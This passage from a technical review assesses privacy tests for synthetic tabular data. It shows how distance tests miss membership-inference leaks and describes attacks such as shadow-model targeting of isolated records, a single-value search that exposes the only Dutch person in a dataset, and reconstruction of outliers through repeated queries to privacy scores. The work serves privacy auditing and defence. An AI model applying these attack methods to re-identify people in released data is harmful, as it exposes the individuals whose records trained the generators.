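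Their attack tests one person against many generators, whereas the membership game in the earlier cases ranks many people against one generator. The researchers train 1,000 generators, half on a dataset that includes the target and half on the same dataset with the target's record replaced by a random other record. The attacker must identify which synthetic tables came from generators trained on the target. Each AUC therefore applies to one person, and an AUC of 0.94 means that a table made with that person's record scores higher than a table made without it 94% of the time.

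The attacker first trains another 1,000 generators as shadow models. For each synthetic table, the attacker counts the rows that match the target on random subsets of columns, such as age and job, or sex, country and education. A classifier then learns how these counts change when the target is in the training set.

In seven of the nine combinations, every synthetic table passed all three tests. Both exceptions used BayNet. On UK Census, 12% of BayNet's tables failed at least one test, and 1.1% failed the distance test. On Bank, 0.4% failed at least one test, and none failed the distance test.

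Yao and colleagues attacked 100 unusual records in each combination. In most combinations, the AUC was at least 0.6 for a substantial share of the records and at least 0.8 for some. The distance tests did not separate risky tables from safe ones. For BayNet on UK Census, the attack worked as well on the tables that passed as on the full set.

Because unusual records may exaggerate the risk, Yao and colleagues then attacked all 1,000 training records for BayNet on Adult. The AUC was at least 0.6 for 200 of them and at least 0.8 for 54. Chance variation in these AUCs is only about 0.02, so it cannot explain the result. Every table in this experiment passed all three tests. In the main experiment with BayNet on Adult, moving the distance test's cut-off anywhere between the minimum and the 10th percentile made no difference.

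As with the 50 copied patients, an average over all 1,000 people would have hidden most of this leak.

### Choosing which records to attack

Few publishers can attack every record. In *Achilles' Heels* (Meeus, Guépin and colleagues, 2023), a single shadow-model attack took 1.5 to 6 hours, so attacking all 1,000 people in a small dataset could take 250 days. Earlier researchers usually attacked a handful of records, chosen at random or because they contained a rare value.

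Meeus and colleagues proposed attacking the most isolated records, meaning the real records with the largest average distance to their five nearest real neighbours. The table gives the average AUC for ten records chosen in each way, with generators trained on 1,000 records. Synthpop generates one column at a time, predicting each from the columns before it.

| Dataset and generator | Random records | Records with a rare value | Most isolated records |
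|---|---|---|---|
| UK Census, Synthpop | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| UK Census, BayNet | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Adult, Synthpop | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Adult, BayNet | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

An auditor who attacked ten random people would have found almost no leak from BayNet on UK Census. Changing the number of neighbours from 1 to 50 hardly affected the results, and a second attack with a very different design also did best on the isolated records. When Meeus and colleagues used PrivBayes, a differentially private version of BayNet, the attacks failed at ε = 1 with every method they used to choose targets.

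The distance between one real person and other real people therefore helps predict who is at risk, even though the distance between synthetic and training records may not reveal whether the generator has leaked. But Yao and colleagues, who chose their 100 unusual records by the same method, found that it missed many of the vulnerable people in the Adult dataset.

A publisher could delete the isolated records before training. In *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025), Plasencia Palacios, Boudewijn and colleagues removed up to 10% of the outliers, and van Breugel and colleagues' density-ratio attack became less successful. But Meeus and colleagues cite research on classifiers in which removing the most vulnerable records made others more vulnerable, and they leave open whether the same happens with synthetic data.

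### The only person from the Netherlands

The most exposed record in Yao and colleagues' nine combinations had an AUC of 0.94, with CTGAN trained on Adult. It belonged to the only person in the dataset whose native country was "Holland-Netherlands". Of the generators trained with this record, 92% produced a table containing that value, while none of those trained without it did.

An attacker could exploit this without shadow models by searching the country column for this value. The search detects the person's participation 92% of the time and raises no false alarms, so its AUC is 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.96, slightly better than the trained classifier's.

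The distance test misses the leak because it compares whole rows. Adult has 15 columns. Suppose one synthetic row has the target's country, "Holland-Netherlands", but differs from the target in nine other columns, while another row has the wrong country and differs in only two others. Counting mismatches, the first row is at distance 9 and the second at distance 3, so the nearest-record distance does not reflect the first row, which reveals the target. Yao and colleagues confirmed that the rows with the telltale value were not the closest ones to the target. Even if one had been the closest, a single row among 1,000 could hardly have moved the 5th percentile.

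For this value, the training set is effectively a sample of one. The other records cannot mask the Dutch person's country, just as the 39,800 ordinary patients could not mask a member of the small group in the heart-failure example. Adding a few dozen Dutch people would change this, but adding thousands of Americans would not.

CTGAN's design probably makes the leak worse. Wang, Cardenas and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Systematic Evaluation of Generative Models on Tabular Transportation Data* that CTGAN chooses training rows according to the logarithm of how often a category occurs. This helps the network learn rare categories, but a value that occurs once in 1,000 rows then comes up in training much more often than one time in 1,000. The generators trained without the record could not produce the value because they build their list of countries from the training data.

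The experiment overstates what an outsider would learn in practice. No one else in Adult came from the Netherlands, but many other people in the United States did. Seeing the value in a published table would prove only that some Dutch person took part. It would identify an individual only if the attacker knew that the population had a single candidate, such as the one Dutch patient of a village clinic.

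A publisher could prevent this leak by merging rare countries into an "other" category before training. Yao and colleagues warn that checking for unique values would still miss leaks from combinations of columns. An attack that learns from examples can find such combinations without anyone specifying them.

### Diffusion models, and what ten datasets can show

Yao and colleagues also tested two diffusion models for tables, TabDDPM and ClavaDDPM, on data from Berka, a Czech bank's database with more than a million transactions. ClavaDDPM can handle several linked tables. The researchers trained ten models of each type and generated one synthetic table from each model. All 20 tables passed the distance test.

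They then attacked 200 members and 200 non-members per model, using 20 shadow models. An attacker with only the synthetic table identified more than 5% of members without a false positive in most cases, and more than 10% in some. An attacker with the model itself identified more than 20% of members for all ten TabDDPM models and for more than half of the ClavaDDPM models.

With only 200 non-members, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5%, but the result is unlikely to be due to chance. If nothing had leaked, the ten highest-scoring records (5% of the members) would all be members only about once in 1,000 tries.

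Researchers who compare generators often skip the pass-or-fail test and report the average distance from synthetic to training records, treating a larger average as safer. Yao and colleagues checked whether this average was related to the share of members found. The table gives the correlations, where 0 means no relationship. If the average were a useful privacy score, the correlation would be strongly negative, because fewer members should be found at larger distances.

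| Model | Attacker with the synthetic table | Attacker with the model |
|---|---|---|
| TabDDPM | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| ClavaDDPM | 0.10 | −0.03 |

Each correlation is based on only ten datasets, so a measured value of −0.03 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.65 to 0.61. The ten models were also of the same type, so their leakage may have varied too little for any score to correlate with it. The average distance did not help rank these similar models by leakage, but the results do not rule out a relationship across models that leak very different amounts.

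A similar caution applies to BayNet on Adult. Yao and colleagues plotted each target's AUC against the average distance of the tables used to attack it and found no relationship. But those tables came from training sets that differed in one record out of 1,000. Their average distances would be nearly the same for a very exposed person as for a safe one, so the plot could hardly have shown a relationship.

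### Reconstructing records from tables that pass

Ganev and De Cristofaro built tables that pass all three tests and still leak private data. One is the holdout set itself. It passes because its distances to the training set are the holdout distances, but publishing it would reveal half of the sensitive records. Another contains a near-copy of every outlier in the training set, plus five copies of one harmless point for every training record. The repeated point raises the 5th percentile of the distances enough to hide the outliers.

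They also tested a filter that some companies use, which deletes any synthetic record too close to a training record. They applied it to 100,000 datasets drawn straight from the population, so no generator had ever used the training records. A plot of the remaining records showed holes around the outliers. The filter itself had exposed them, a danger that Platzer and Reutterer warned about.

Ganev and De Cristofaro's main attack reconstructs whole records without starting from a known target. Some companies let customers generate as many tables as they like and see the privacy scores for each. The software calculates those scores from the real training records, so every score reveals a little about them. By generating many tables and comparing the scores, Ganev and De Cristofaro recovered between 78% and 100% of the outliers in the training data. They used five types of generator and several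 datasets, and the attack relied only on tables that passed the tests.

Training the generator with differential privacy does not stop this attack, because the scores come directly from the real records, without that protection. The attack requires repeated access to both the generator and the scores. A hospital that publishes one table and keeps its scores private is not vulnerable to it, though the table could still leak in the ways that Yao and colleagues found.

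### The case for distances

Distance tests do catch copying. Plasencia Palacios and colleagues planted leaks of known size by mixing real training records into otherwise safe tables. Their distance score, which counts synthetic records unusually close to real ones, rose from about 0 with no leak to 1 when the whole training set leaked. Several of these researchers work for Aindo, as do Scassola and colleagues.

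They also overtrained RealTabFormer until its loss on validation data was twice the best value. The distance score rose from almost 0 to between 0.48 and 0.57 on three datasets, and an attack that looks for unique combinations of values also became more successful. When they overtrained Synthpop on Texas hospital records, both the score and the attack's success stayed low. The distance score was a reasonable guide to leakage in these tests, but the leaks were copies of whole rows or overfitting across much of the table, which distances are suited to detecting.

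The amount of computation a privacy test needs matters because many researchers run no test. Plasencia Palacios and colleagues describe a review of 92 papers, of which 78 involved synthetic data for privacy purposes but only 39 measured privacy in any way. Scassola and colleagues report that a distance test needs one generator and takes less than 0.2 seconds on 1,000 records, while the shadow-model attack in the same comparison needs 1,200 generators for each target.

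Scassola and colleagues compared several tests on 11 generators and three datasets, with 1,000 training records each. Their distance test measures the share of training records that lie closer to a synthetic record than to a holdout record, and a share above 50% signals a leak. The table shows some of the results, with AUCs in the last three columns. The typical and isolated targets are one record each.

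| Dataset and generator | Share closer to a synthetic record | DOMIAS, all records | Shadow models, typical record | Shadow models, most isolated record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, BayNet | 76% | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Adult, CTGAN | 13% | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| UK Census, Synthpop | 50% | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| California, CTGAN | 9% | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| California, Synthpop | 41% | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.86 |

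The distance test gave a consistent warning in 3 of 33 cases, while shadow models aimed at the most isolated record did so in 19 of 21. The row for CTGAN on the California housing data shows why. Only 9% of training records were closer to a synthetic record than to a record outside the training set, so the output was a poor imitation of the data. DOMIAS, van Breugel and colleagues' attack, did no better than guessing across all records. Shadow models also did no better than guessing on a typical record, but the most isolated record was badly exposed.

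Scassola and colleagues' result for BayNet on Adult seems to contradict that of Yao and colleagues, whose distance test passed the same generator on the same dataset with the same number of records. The two groups used different tests, but the leaks also differed in how many people they affected. In Scassola and colleagues' experiment even a typical record had an AUC of 0.82, while in Yao and colleagues' the AUC stayed below 0.6 for four in five people. The two groups may have configured the network differently. A distance test can miss a leak that affects a minority even if it detects one that affects nearly everyone.

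Scassola and colleagues' own low-compute test, ReMIA, has a related limit. Across datasets and generators, its score correlated with the results of attacks on a typical record (rank correlation 0.64), but only weakly with those on the most isolated record (0.17).

### Modelling the distances

Pathak, Basak and Jana (2026), in *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators*, argue that shadow models are impractical for some publishers. They imagine a company that holds billions of records, refreshes them every week and wants to release a new synthetic table each time. Training many extra generators before each release would be expensive, and the delay would make the data less valuable.

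Their alternative keeps the distances but replaces the pass-or-fail rule with a probability:

1. Train the generator on half of the real records and keep the other half out.
2. Measure the distance from every real record to its nearest synthetic record.
3. Fit one kernel density estimate to the members' distances and another to the non-members'. Each distance is a single number, so this avoids the difficulty of estimating densities in many dimensions.
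4. For a record at distance d, divide the height of the members' curve at d by the sum of the two heights.

If the members' curve is 6 high at some distance and the non-members' curve is 2 high, a record at that distance has a 75% probability of being a member. The table shows how often the method was right when it labeled every record above 50% a member. Guessing would be right half the time. MIMIC-IV contains intensive-care and other hospital records, Texas-100X has hospital stays, and Nexoid has answers to a COVID-19 risk survey.

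| Dataset | CTGAN | ADS-GAN | DPGAN | TabDDPM | TVAE | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | 76% | 74% | 59% | 80% | 89% | 68% |
| UK Census | 50% | 50% | 58% | 50% | 50% | 63% |
| Texas-100X | 84% | 71% | 71% | 50% | 78% | 98% |
| Nexoid | 51% | 50% | 50% | 52% | 54% | 58% |

Some of these results are hard to believe as measures of leakage. The Texas generators trained on about 460,000 records, yet the attack was right 98% of the time against the Bayesian network and 71% of the time against DPGAN, a GAN with differential privacy. The two halves of the data may have differed to begin with. Pathak and colleagues say they divided each dataset into two equal parts, but do not say the split was random. The Texas records come from 441 hospitals, so splitting the file in order could have let the attack tell hospitals apart.

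They also report that on UK Census the attack finds between 10% and 100% of members at a false-positive rate of one in a million, including for TVAE, where the attack's accuracy was 50%. The test had only about 85,000 non-members, so it could not measure a rate that low. The nearest distances also took at most 14 distinct values, and for TVAE the distances for members and non-members were statistically indistinguishable. An attack based on those distances cannot find a tenth of the members with almost no false alarms.

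The method above requires the true membership labels, which a publisher has but an attacker does not. Pathak and colleagues propose that attackers first guess the labels from the distances. This version beat a simple distance threshold on F1, the score Morris and colleagues also used. But on MIMIC-IV its F1 rose only to about 0.67, which anyone can get by calling every record a member.

The method's speed is clearer. On the same 20-core computer, the shadow-model attack on CTGAN took 18 to 21 hours to assess ten records, while the new method took between 27 seconds and 15 minutes to assess tens or hundreds of thousands. Calculating the distances beforehand took another 30 to 90 minutes on graphics processors. Pathak and colleagues estimate an average speed-up of about 200,000 times, assuming that a publisher would otherwise attack every record with shadow models. A publisher who attacked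 only the ten most isolated records would save hours rather than years. Pathak and colleagues did not compare the accuracy of the two methods.

The method would also miss the person from the Netherlands, because the probability depends only on the distance to the nearest synthetic record. Tests that take little compute are a reasonable first check for a large table that changes every week, but a publisher should also search for values and combinations that only one person has.

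The GDPR gives some support to modest testing. Plasencia Palacios and colleagues note that the GDPR's standard covers the means of identification an attacker is reasonably likely to use, considering cost and time. An attack that requires 1,000 generators may fall outside that standard. But exploiting a leak can take much less work than finding it. Yao and colleagues trained thousands of models to find the leak, and an attacker can exploit it by searching one column.

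### Why distances can track size and miss individuals

Zhumagambetov and colleagues trained generators on different numbers of hospital patients and found that the distance gap and attack success rose and fell together. Yao and colleagues found almost no connection between distances and attack success. Both results can be right because the studies varied different things.

Suppose an attack has an AUC of 0.8 for everyone when there are 100 training records. With 10,000 records, the AUC is 0.5 for everyone except five isolated people, for whom it is 0.9. The average AUC falls from 0.8 to 0.5002, and the average distance gap shrinks with it. The gap predicts the attack's success very well across the two dataset sizes, but it doesn't reveal the risk to the five people in the larger dataset.

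The hospital study compared averages across training set sizes. Yao and colleagues kept the size fixed and compared people. Because size did not vary, the remaining differences were between individuals, which a single number for the whole table cannot describe.

The two studies also measured distance differently. The hospital study's gap compares how far members and non-members are from the same synthetic table, so the effect of a poor generator largely cancels out. The pass-or-fail test compares synthetic records with real ones, so a poor generator makes a table more likely to pass. Some of Yao and colleagues' criticism therefore applies to that test but not to every use of distances.

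As a compromise, Wang and colleagues suggest dividing a low percentile of the distances from training records to their nearest synthetic record by the same percentile for holdout records. A ratio below 1 suggests overfitting. Because a low percentile focuses on the members closest to the synthetic data, it should detect a small group of copied people sooner than an average would. It still depends on whole-row distances, so it would not detect a single revealing value.

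Publishers can also combine the approaches. *CoRTeC* (2026), which proposes a differentially private way to release tables, reports distances for Adult alongside four membership attacks on 3,000 members and 3,000 non-members. To check that the attacks can detect a leak, it also runs them on a table of real training rows presented as synthetic data. These attacks test many people against one release, so they could overlook a leak that affects only one person. The differential privacy guarantee, at ε = 2, covers each person separately.

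None of these experiments followed the same isolated people as the training set grew from hundreds of records to hundreds of thousands. Scassola and colleagues leave the effect of training size to future work, and the main obstacle is the computation needed to train shadow models.
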